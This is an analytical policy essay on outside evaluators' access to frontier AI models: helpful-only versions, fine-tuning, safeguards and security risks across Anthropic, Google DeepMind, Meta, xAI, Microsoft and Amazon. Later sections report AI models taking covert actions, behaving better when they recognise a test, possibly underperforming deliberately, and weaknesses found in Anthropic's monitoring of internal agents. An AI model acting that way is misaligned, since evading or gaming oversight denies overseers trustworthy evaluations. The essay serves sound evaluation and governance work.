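| First (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; limited redactions |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

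The first tier falls short of Amodei's promise and of the RSP. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Because it needs approval to publish, its work doesn't seem to count as a full external review under the policy, which leaves reviewers free to publish anything that isn't confidential. Anthropic says the restriction suits new evaluators who are still learning how its models work, and that it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom afterwards. But an approval right is a poor way to deal with inexperience, since a right to correct factual errors would be enough.

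Even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic worries that details of the architecture could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but it tries to share those details when the stakes justify it. METR also keeps the six evaluators' work hidden from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

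Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists the conditions Anthropic sets for good evaluation, including access to its models and to information about how it trained them and how their safeguards work. This standard is broad, but it doesn't specify which versions count as "the models."

### Whether any of this includes fine-tuning

*Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes what METR wrote when it was still part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC): reliably judging GPT-4's risky abilities would require the final version of the model and fine-tuning by ARC itself. METR also described its early pre-release work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal, and called for formal commitments on access.

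Anthropic hasn't made such a commitment on fine-tuning. The RSP doesn't offer fine-tuning to outsiders, and the 2024 passage on it concerned the company's own tests. The September card mentions versions with and without harmlessness training, but Anthropic trained both.

Employee-like access may in practice include querying helpful-only models and fine-tuning, though no text guarantees either. Anthropic's risk assessors can presumably query helpful-only models, since the company reports results from them, and some may fine-tune models too. If METR's tools really are on a par with theirs, its six staff should be able to do the same. The ban on seeing the architecture needn't prevent fine-tuning, because the training can run on Anthropic's servers.

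But this would depend on a private agreement with one evaluator. SecureBio, which might want to train a model on biology data, couldn't claim the same. METR has said its report will openly describe the scope, access and limitations of its work, so it should show whether the six could fine-tune a Claude model.

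## Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

Anthropic gives METR's six evaluators access that its safety policy doesn't promise to anyone. Google DeepMind also gives outside testers more access than its policy requires, but has often not named them. xAI reports giving even more, though nobody outside the company has confirmed this. Meta differs because it published the weights of its main models for years. There is little public evidence on whether Microsoft or Amazon gives outside testers more than its policy requires.

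### Google's framework

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is dated 17 April. It still seems to apply, because Google assessed Gemini 4 in October against a type of threshold that this version introduced.

The framework is built around Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches one when, "absent mitigation measures", it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, for example by giving people with modest resources real help with a biological weapon. The new Tracked Capability Levels mark the point where the harm could be significant but not severe. Google assesses a model's capabilities before first releasing it outside the company. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version has improved enough to undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk.

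Google's framework qualifies every mention of outsiders. It says Google involves external parties "where required or appropriate", consults external experts "as needed" when a model gets close to a threshold, and reviews external evaluations "as appropriate". It doesn't define any of these phrases. "Where required" presumably refers to laws and codes, including the EU Code of Practice, which Google has signed. An evaluator who wants the version with the fewest safeguards therefore has a much better argument under the Code than under Google's framework.

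Version 3.1 has no clause on which model version outsiders receive. It doesn't mention helpful-only models, and the only fine-tuning it mentions is safety fine-tuning, which is a safeguard. In its own tests, Google seeks to apply "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations". Scaffolding is software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. The other augmentations could include fine-tuning, but Google doesn't commit to that.

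The omission is odd because the framework depends on testing without safeguards. Google first assesses "inherent" risk, meaning what the model could contribute to without mitigations, and then the "residual" risk that remains with mitigations in place. Anyone checking Google's conclusion about inherent risk needs a version that answers requests the safeguards would block.

Google's definition of "model" allows a test of one version to count as a test of the model. It treats checkpoints and versions as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, and "model" may refer to any one of them. The EU Code's glossary also groups versions together, but under its definition a developer that tests only the release version has left part of the model untested. Google's approach is reasonable when the versions differ slightly in skill, but much less so when one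 of them refuses most of the test.

Two other passages support access for outside evaluators. Google may give a model to "a small number of trusted testers" before assessing its capabilities, provided the responsible internal body accepts the risk, so the framework doesn't prevent early access to a version with few safeguards. Google also concedes that others may work harder to bring out a model's abilities than it does in its own assessments. This would be a good reason to let outsiders fine-tune the model, but Google concludes only that its evaluations should be conservative. It doesn't apply this concern to AI research, because it doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into that than Google does.

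In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk considered the update an improvement overall but criticised its reliance on internal judgment "with limited external accountability". That criticism seems right, at least on outside testing, because Google decides whether a test is appropriate and has set no standard against which others could judge that decision.

### What Google's testers received

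At the start of April 2025, people could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google hadn't published a model card, the safety summary that usually comes with a launch. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had done "pre-release testing", and mentioned internal development evaluations and "assurance evaluations". According to a timeline in *Open Letter Background Information* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns against the AI race, Google didn't answer direct questions about whether the UK's AI Security Institute had taken part. Google published the card on 16 April without mentioning outside testing. On 28 April it added a mention of "third party external testers" but didn't name them.

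The Future of Life Institute published more details that November, drawing on Google's technical report and survey answers. The testers covered autonomous systems, cybersecurity, weapons and risks to society. They had, at most, black-box access to a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters disabled. One tester had continuous access for three to five weeks, longer than the week or less that outsiders got with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google capped the number of queries testers could send, and it kept their prompts and the model's answers only if they agreed to share them.

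The survey treats disabled filters and a helpful-only model as separate levels of access, so Google's testers presumably had a model that kept its refusal training. In the first section's worked example, if switching off the filters cut refusals from 70% to 40%, the score would rise from 18% to 36% (0.60 × 0.60), still below the 50% alarm threshold.

Google's outside testers chose their own methods, and Google paid them for their time. Google's own staff then reviewed the outputs, rated how severe the harm was and wrote the reports.

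Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes testing of "a similar earlier version" of the model by "specialist independent groups" that it doesn't name. Google found no material change in capability between that version and the final one. Google also ran its own full set of weapons evaluations on an earlier version, then ran limited extra tests on the final model. For a capability test, using an earlier version matters less than which safeguards were active.

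Google's general description of the outside testing doesn't specify which safeguards the testers' version had. Google calls the results a baseline for anticipating how safety will improve "as we deploy further mitigations", which suggests that this version lacked some of the final safeguards. The missing safeguards could have been anything from a single classifier to all of the refusal training.

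This affects how to interpret the results. The outside testers for chemical and biological risks found that Gemini 3 Pro might save time for trained users but was of little use to less skilled ones, and sometimes set them back, because its answers lacked detail and novelty. A model might leave out detail because it doesn't know it, or because its training taught it to be vague about weapons. If the model was trained to be vague, the finding is reassuring about its safeguards but not about its abilities. Testers of radiological and nuclear risks rated its potential for misuse as moderate, the second of four levels, and the same doubt applies to that rating.

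In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside experts who test its models, including Gemini 3. Earlier, thezvi had complained that if the testers had been named, they could at least have confirmed the basic facts when the model came out. People could also have asked them which version they had, which was the only way to find out because Google wrote up the findings itself.

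### Gemini 4 and the version without cyber guardrails

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives outside testing more space than before, with one general section and others on weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. Its assessment of whether the model has reached the loss-of-control thresholds has no section labeled as outside testing.

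Google's own conclusions concern a version without safeguards. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, quotes the company as saying it couldn't rule out "the unmitigated model approaching" its critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons, or its tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. That tracked level covers a model's ability to notice the details of its situation and get round basic oversight. An independent test on a version that doesn't refuse would be most useful in close cases like these. thezvi found Google's report frustrating because it often gave scores with no way to tell what they meant.

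The unmitigated model would also behave very differently from the product. Google screens Argon during use with several kinds of classifier, probes of the model's internal activity, and monitors that read its chain of thought.

Google has meanwhile shared a less restricted version of Argon with outsiders who aren't evaluators. It said it would release the model "without cyber guardrails" to trusted defenders and its own staff, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*. The defenders get it through the Fairwind Program, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*. "Without cyber guardrails" could mean that Google removed refusal training or only the outer filters. The phrase covers only cybersecurity, so the safeguards on biology may well have stayed on.

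Even so, Google would now find it hard to argue that a version with reduced cyber safeguards is too dangerous to share with evaluators. It has judged the risk acceptable for vetted companies defending their networks, and evaluators could go through the same vetting. Biology is different because defenders have no comparable everyday use for a model that discusses pathogens freely, and Google may never have set up a way to share one.

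The US government also gets early access to Argon. The Standard's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* describes this access as voluntary and doesn't mention a version. Google's May 2026 agreement with CAISI may specify the version, but its terms are unpublished.

### The double-blind pilot

In August 2026 Google tried out a way to keep a test secret from the developer and the model secret from the tester. Normally either the evaluators risk revealing their questions to the company, or the company risks losing its weights. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how Google avoided both problems.

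The test runs inside an enclave, a sealed area of computer hardware whose contents neither party can read. The pilot used chips in Google's cloud, with cryptographic checks that both the model and the questions stayed private. Software called PySyft managed the process. Each side submitted its confidential material, both approved the code, and the enclave ran it.

The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, the non-profit that develops PySyft. AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, ran unreleased prompts from the benchmark consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own. Neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the model's responses. Anthropic and the UK's institute had tried the method in 2024, but only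 with GPT-2 and a public dataset, neither of which was confidential.

None of this directly addresses which model version is tested. Neither account specifies which safeguards were on, and the enclave would work the same way with the release version or a helpful-only one. Keeping the questions secret stops a company from raising its score by preparing for them, but refusals can still lower the score.

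An enclave might help indirectly, because a company worried about losing its weights could run a helpful-only model inside one and let evaluators query it there. Training the model on an evaluator's private data might also be possible, though the pilot involved only running prompts.

But if Google can't see the prompts or the responses, it can't notice an evaluator asking for help with a real attack. That matters little for Flash-Lite but a lot for a model that refuses nothing. An evaluator who can't inspect the weights also has to trust the company about which version is being tested. The hardware can in principle prove that the sealed model is the one both sides agreed on, but not how the company trained it. To check that the model doesn't refuse, the evaluator would have to ask it some harmful questions and count the refusals.

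### Meta's open weights, and what closing them changes

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, when its main models were still the open-weight Llama family. Under the framework, Meta consults outside experts on how a model might cause catastrophic harm and prepares the version it tests to reflect tools an attacker might add. The framework does not seem to specify whether outsiders will test a model before release, or which version they would get. The Future of Life Institute's comparison lists outside testing of Llama 4 as "Not Mentioned."

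After release, though, outsiders had more access to Llama 4 than any framework in this field promises. Someone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it with any data and any loss function and examine all its internal activity. Filters that run separately from the model apply only if the user installs them. Meta also published Llama 4's pretrained versions, from before instruction training, so outsiders didn't have to remove the refusals to study the underlying model.

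So for an open-weight model, the differences between versions nearly disappear on the day of release. But if an outside team then got an alarming result, Meta could not recall the copies, just as OpenAI could not recall gpt-oss.

The usual security argument against early access is also weakest here. A company that plans to publish a model's weights in a month can hardly claim that letting a few vetted evaluators fine-tune it now would add much danger. A leak would be serious if the evaluators found something bad enough to cancel the release, but the company could guard against that by keeping the weights on its own servers until the tests were finished.

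Then in April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark without publishing the weights. Outsiders can use the product with its safeguards on, but they now depend on Meta for the deeper access that used to follow release. Meta's promises to evaluators therefore matter much more than they did for Llama.

Evaluators also have unusually little else to rely on, since Meta hasn't signed the EU Code and NIST hasn't named it as having a testing agreement. Researchers now have to ask Meta if they want to fine-tune its best model, which they could do without asking in 2025.

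### xAI's answers

Judging by what it reported, xAI offered outside testers more than Google did. It told the Future of Life Institute that external testers of Grok 4 had access to a helpful-only or base model with no filters, in at least one case for more than five weeks. The testers finished before xAI deployed the model widely inside the company. xAI also said it released the same version that went through the final round of safety tests. The testers could publish after a company review, which might involve redactions.

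If xAI's survey answer is accurate, its testers had close to the access a capability evaluator would want, apart from fine-tuning. But the answer is weak evidence because it is unverified, particularly since it is so flattering to xAI, and xAI didn't name the testers, so nobody can ask them to confirm it. Google gave testers shallower access with filters off, but its own technical report also discusses the testing.

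The answer also describes what happened with one model and cites no clause that would oblige xAI to do the same again. The company used to call its policy a risk management framework. xAI's April *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) calls it the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework and cites a 2025 text. The card describes the company's own tests of what Grok could contribute to weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Outside evaluators have a firmer basis for access in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code, which xAI signed, and CAISI has had an agreement with the company since May.

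### Microsoft and Amazon

The Future of Life Institute's comparison of outside testing covers eight developers, but not Microsoft or Amazon. It mentions Microsoft only because the company's red team tested GPT-5 for OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon both published frameworks in February 2025 and have signed the EU Code.

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework comes closest of the five to addressing fine-tuning. When Microsoft tests for a dangerous ability, it can try to bring that ability out by methods that include fine-tuning the model, and its efforts should reflect the resources available to the relevant attackers. Qualified outside experts take part where Microsoft thinks it appropriate. They seem to help with Microsoft's own evaluation, which doesn't necessarily mean they may fine-tune the model themselves.

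Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework rightly separates tests of a model's maximum capabilities from tests of its safeguards. Amazon also has specialist firms and academics attack its models. Like Microsoft, it does not seem to promise them any particular version, so an outside firm could end up testing maximum capabilities on a model suited only to testing safeguards.

The table covers what the frameworks offer outside evaluators, and adds what the companies do in practice where that goes further.

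| Framework | Version with safeguards off | Helpful-only version | Fine-tunable access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Not promised; filters off for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Meta, February 2025 | No apparent promise | No apparent promise | No apparent promise; anyone can fine-tune published weights |
| xAI, 2025 | No clause cited in its survey answers | No clause cited; xAI says it gave one for Grok 4 | None reported |
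| Microsoft, February 2025 | No apparent promise | No apparent promise | Part of Microsoft's own testing; no apparent promise to outsiders |
| Amazon, February 2025 | No apparent promise | No apparent promise | No apparent promise |

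## Standards from evaluators and industry, and the security objection

Most developers' frameworks don't specify which version of a model an outside evaluator gets, and none clearly promises outsiders the right to fine-tune it. Companies, evaluators and researchers have also written standards meant for the whole field. These are voluntary, but they could still matter in law because the EU Code defines best practice by what developers accept as the best methods. A regulator could therefore reasonably consult a document that developers wrote together.

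### What the companies jointly endorse

The main document of this kind is the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and its report describes how they use outside testers. It matches versions to jobs:

- Outsiders who rerun the developer's own tests may need a "near-identical" version to the one the developer used.
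- Outsiders who attack the safeguards may need a model with "representative safeguards in place".
- For outsiders who test capabilities with their own methods, a "representative model version" may be enough, and one with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful".

The first two pairings make sense, but the third is too weak, because refusals can hide a dangerous ability, as in the first section's worked example. The Forum prefers representative models because findings should reflect "real-world capabilities rather than development artifacts". That is a good reason to use them to test tendencies or safeguards, but not capabilities.

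The report doesn't use the term "helpful-only" or mention fine-tuning. According to the report, developers should provide "only the minimum information necessary", and evaluators should show they can handle privileged access before receiving it. The Forum presents this as a description of current practice, not a standard. But Forum members Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have also signed the EU Code, which came out less than a month before the report. The Code is more demanding and lists the model version with the fewest safeguards.

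### What evaluators and auditors ask for

Evaluators have their own network, the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, used its invitation to the launch, *AI Evaluator Forum*, to promise a new standard for independent evaluations. The network's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions that include "sufficient technical access".

The phrase most naturally means that access must be sufficient for the test, and access to a model that refuses most of the questions isn't sufficient for a capability test. But it doesn't specify a model version or mention fine-tuning, so a developer could read it differently.

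Even a vague common minimum could help evaluators bargain with developers. Developers decide who gets access and in what form, and researchers who probe their models risk losing that access, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out. An evaluator that turns down an unsuitable version may lose the work to a less demanding rival. If the leading evaluators all insist on the same minimum, the developer has fewer other evaluators to turn to.

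Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing organisation AVERI, is much more specific. Its minimum is the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning access, versions with reduced mitigations, the relevant tools, and the model's activations (the internal values it computes while producing an answer). Apollo also wants outside evaluators to have whatever access the developer's own testers relied on, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it or that an alternative works as well. Like the Commission's power to ask for employee-level access, this parity rule alone doesn't get evaluators a helpful-only version if the developer never makes one. The minimum covers that case, at least if "reduced mitigations" means that the model seldom refuses.

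Apollo's business is testing models, so it would benefit from the access it recommends. Readers can still check its reasons, which the last part of this section examines.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, approach the question from the other end. They ask how far a reader should trust an audit, and propose four AI Assurance Levels, each with the access needed to support it:

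- **Level 1, limited assurance,** takes between a few weeks and a few months. The auditor queries several checkpoints or variants, reads the chain of thought and can switch classifiers on and off. The cost might be $300,000 to $600,000.
- **Level 2, moderate assurance,** takes months and might cost $1 million or more. The auditor has grey-box access and can "remove and examine all mitigations".
- **Level 3, high assurance,** runs for years, with white-box access to all the company's models and authority to examine any decision.
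- **Level 4, very high assurance,** aims to catch a company that is actively trying to deceive its auditors.

They recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they considered the top two levels not yet feasible.

The floor has a gap because switching off classifiers leaves refusal training in place, and the "variants" might not include a helpful-only model. A level 1 auditor could spend three weeks with a model that refuses most of the test and truthfully report that it found no evidence of a dangerous ability. Level 2 closes this gap because refusal training is also a mitigation. To remove it, the developer would normally have to supply a helpful-only version or let the auditor train the refusals away. Brundage and colleagues also write that finding the upper limit of a system's risks depends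 on testing versions without guardrails, so they might accept a stricter floor for capability tests.

| Proposal | Safeguards | Helpful-only version | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Representative, for attacks on safeguards | Limited safety training "may potentially be helpful" | Not mentioned |
| AEF-1's phrase "sufficient technical access" | Depends on the test | Not named | Not named |
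| Brundage and colleagues, level 1 | Classifiers can be switched off | Possible among the variants | Not listed |
| Brundage and colleagues, level 2 | All can be removed | Implied | Likely, as part of deeper access |
| Apollo Research | Reduced | Named as an example | Part of the minimum |

Brundage and colleagues add two ideas that would help with any of these standards. First, they warn against "portfolio blindness", where an auditor examines a company's best-known or best-behaved system while a riskier variant exists elsewhere. A level 2 auditor would therefore check statistically whether the audited model matches the one the company deploys. Second, they want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. This would give companies some reason to follow a voluntary standard, because withholding a helpful-only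 model would count against them in the published result.

### The security objection

Developers have a serious reason to hesitate before giving evaluators a helpful-only version. A dishonest evaluator, or a criminal using an honest evaluator's account, could get help with a weapon or a cyberattack just by asking.

Theft would be worse, because the developer couldn't switch off a stolen copy. But stealing the helpful-only version instead of the release version would only save the thief the work of training the refusals away.

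Fine-tuning access carries more risk because it lets outsiders change the model. They might teach it something dangerous or produce a training set that would help others do the same.

Finally, every outside account is another way in. An attacker who can't get past a large company's defences may try a small non-profit with access to the same model. Suppose that 30 people at several evaluators have accounts, and that an attacker has a 1% chance of compromising each account in a year. If these chances are independent, the chance of getting into at least one is

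1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

The figures are invented, and one break-in at an evaluator could expose all its accounts at once. But the figures show why a developer might worry about the number of testers even if it trusts each one.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rate these dangers systematically in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They wrote the report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including people from AI labs and evaluators. It covers private evaluators and independent researchers testing closed models, but not government regulators.

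Their matrix shows how much each of seven kinds of access contributes to different harms. "High" means the access is a main route to the harm, which would otherwise be much harder to cause. "Medium" means it helps substantially, and "low" means it contributes little or only indirectly. The three kinds of access most relevant here score as follows.

| Risk | Querying the model | Reading its internals | Changing it, including by fine-tuning |
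|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Learning enough to build a similar model | Low | Medium | Not rated |
| Tampering with the model | Not rated | Not rated | High |
| Getting past its safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Using it to cause real harm | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium | Medium |
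| Access that outlasts the evaluation | Medium | Not rated | High |

Google, which has an obvious interest in how much access developers must give evaluators, supported the project. Even so, Hurel and colleagues oppose blanket restrictions and want developers to match protections to each risk. The ratings are judgements, which they call indicative, and two need adjusting before anyone uses them to decide which version an evaluator should get.

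The matrix sorts access by what an outsider can do and doesn't distinguish between versions of the model. Querying is rated "high" only for getting past the safeguards, a risk that hardly applies to a helpful-only model because it has no trained refusals. The danger with such a model is that it helps with harmful requests, so querying it should probably be rated higher than "medium" for real harm. The matrix therefore understates the developers' case on this point.

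Hurel and colleagues seem to overstate the risk of letting evaluators fine-tune a model. They group uploading a dataset for the developer to train on in the same row as full power to rewrite the weights. They consider tampering especially serious because the change lasts and affects everyone who later uses the model. But if the developer fine-tunes a separate copy for the evaluator and deletes it afterwards, customers never use the altered model. The evaluator might still misuse that copy, but that risk is much the same as with a helpful-only version.

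### How far the replies go

The worst case is a leak of the model's weights. If the weights stay on the developer's own servers, outside researchers have no copy to leak. Hurel and colleagues recall that in February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights were leaked on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Remote access still has risks, because a rival with enough of a model's answers can use them to train an imitation. Limits on the number and type of queries make that harder.

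Testing on the developer's premises gives stronger protection than remote testing. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that remote testers often need credentials that work over the internet, where attackers can steal them. On site, evaluators can use the company's computers in a secure room, under escort if necessary. Deeper access on site can therefore be more secure than shallow remote access.

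Hurel and colleagues list further controls on people and accounts. Developers and evaluators can screen staff, log and review sessions, and agree how quickly an evaluator must report a dangerous discovery. Developers can confine fine-tuning to a sandbox, require hardware security keys and make credentials expire automatically. In the invented example, closing the 30 accounts after a month instead of a year would cut the chance of a break-in from 26% to about 2.5%.

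They assign the technical controls to the developer and most of the procedures and contracts to both sides. A developer that refuses access because an evaluator's security is weak may therefore be able to fix much of the problem itself. Companies have also managed the risk before. Charnock and colleagues cite tests by METR and SecureBio of "helpful-only or rail-free model variants" among evaluations that outsiders typically ran through an API.

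A vetted evaluator can still remember a dangerous answer, and transcripts stored on its computers may leak after its access to the model has ended. Hurel and colleagues want evaluators to have rules for storing and keeping transcripts, but the developer has to trust evaluators to follow them.

Logging also creates a conflict between spotting misuse and keeping the evaluator's questions secret, as in the dispute over the Commission's inspections. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) observe that developers and evaluators both have secrets to protect. For a helpful-only model, a sensible compromise might be for a third party to hold the logs and open them only if there is evidence of misuse.

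A third danger comes from the model itself. Hurel and colleagues' analysis, published in May 2026, covers only people who attack a system or make mistakes. The incidents at Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute came two months later. Isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented them, but better vetting would not have.

Evaluators also have no recognised security standard to meet. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) contrasts AI with nuclear energy, which has international guidelines and national regulators. The Frontier Model Forum demands that evaluators prove their security first, which would be fair if evaluators knew what proof was enough. Until they do, a developer that is really worried about embarrassment can cite security instead, and outsiders will struggle to tell the difference.

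The security objection is a good reason to set conditions on access, with stricter ones for fine-tuning and work with model internals. But the developer can usually reduce the risk by controlling where and how the test takes place, so the objection doesn't justify giving a capability evaluator only the release version. The EU Code similarly requires suitable security for the evaluation.

### Why the right version may not be enough

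Even a helpful-only model may behave better when it recognises a test, which is Apollo's main argument for white-box access.

Apollo's evidence includes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and measured how often it then took covert actions. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed reasoning about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning. An evaluator with ordinary query access couldn't have run this experiment, because it requires changing the model's reasoning partway through.

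A model can also recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of unspoken awareness of being tested in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned it in only 0.8%. An evaluator who read only the chain of thought would have missed most of these signs.

This is a strong argument for giving activations to evaluators who test for deception. It is less relevant to tests of whether a model can explain how to make a pathogen, though a model that deliberately underperforms could spoil those too. Methods for interpreting internal activity are also immature, and a signal that looks like awareness may mean something else. Apollo wants evaluators to have access to activations by default wherever there are reasonable grounds to suspect that a model recognises tests or deliberately underperforms on them. It adds that if a company has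 a tool for reducing the model's sense of being tested, outside evaluators should get an equivalent.

White-box access again raises the security objection, because Hurel and colleagues rate reading a model's internals as high risk for both theft and accidental exposure. Apollo Research suggests isolated environments but leaves the details to researchers. Apollo also argues separately for outside reviews of training runs, and proposes that the reviewers see the sensitive material and publish only their conclusion. This would protect the developer's secrets, but the public would have to trust the reviewers without seeing the evidence.

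Other risks depend on what a company lets its own AI agents do and how it monitors them, so they don't show up in the model itself. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend embedded assessments, in which evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of its risk assessors or senior alignment researchers.

Two early trials had mixed results. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about. METR described one as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. That summer, METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They received more complete records on request but couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant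 infrastructure data.

The OpenAI case shows that working inside the company doesn't guarantee an evaluator access to any particular version of the model. What "employee-like" access includes depends on which employee's access the evaluator is given. Charnock and colleagues propose that the company provide anything else evaluators request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it must share with them. Under that rule, an embedded evaluator could ask for a helpful-only version or the means to fine-tune the model, and would at least learn why if the company refused.

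Embedding evaluators also has drawbacks. While on site, they may overhear trade secrets unrelated to their work. Charnock and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before evaluators can join a competitor, and note that the company's own employees may be able to move to one directly. A harder problem is that few organisations can do this work, and they may have to take staff off tests of unreleased models. Closer scrutiny of a company's offices could therefore mean less thorough testing of its next model before release.

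METR also assesses risk across companies, including in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. It has piloted frontier risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Companies have given METR access and free use of their models, but METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments. It therefore faces less financial pressure than a paid contractor, though it still depends on the companies for continued access.

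Better access also doesn't make a company act on what evaluators find. Apollo advised Anthropic not to release an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic fixed the underlying problem, but Apollo had no power to make it do so. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly, including any recommendations that the company hasn't yet addressed. A senior employee would be accountable for the company's response, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. The company could still launch a model against the evaluators' advice, but it would have to publish which recommendations it intends to adopt, so the public would know.
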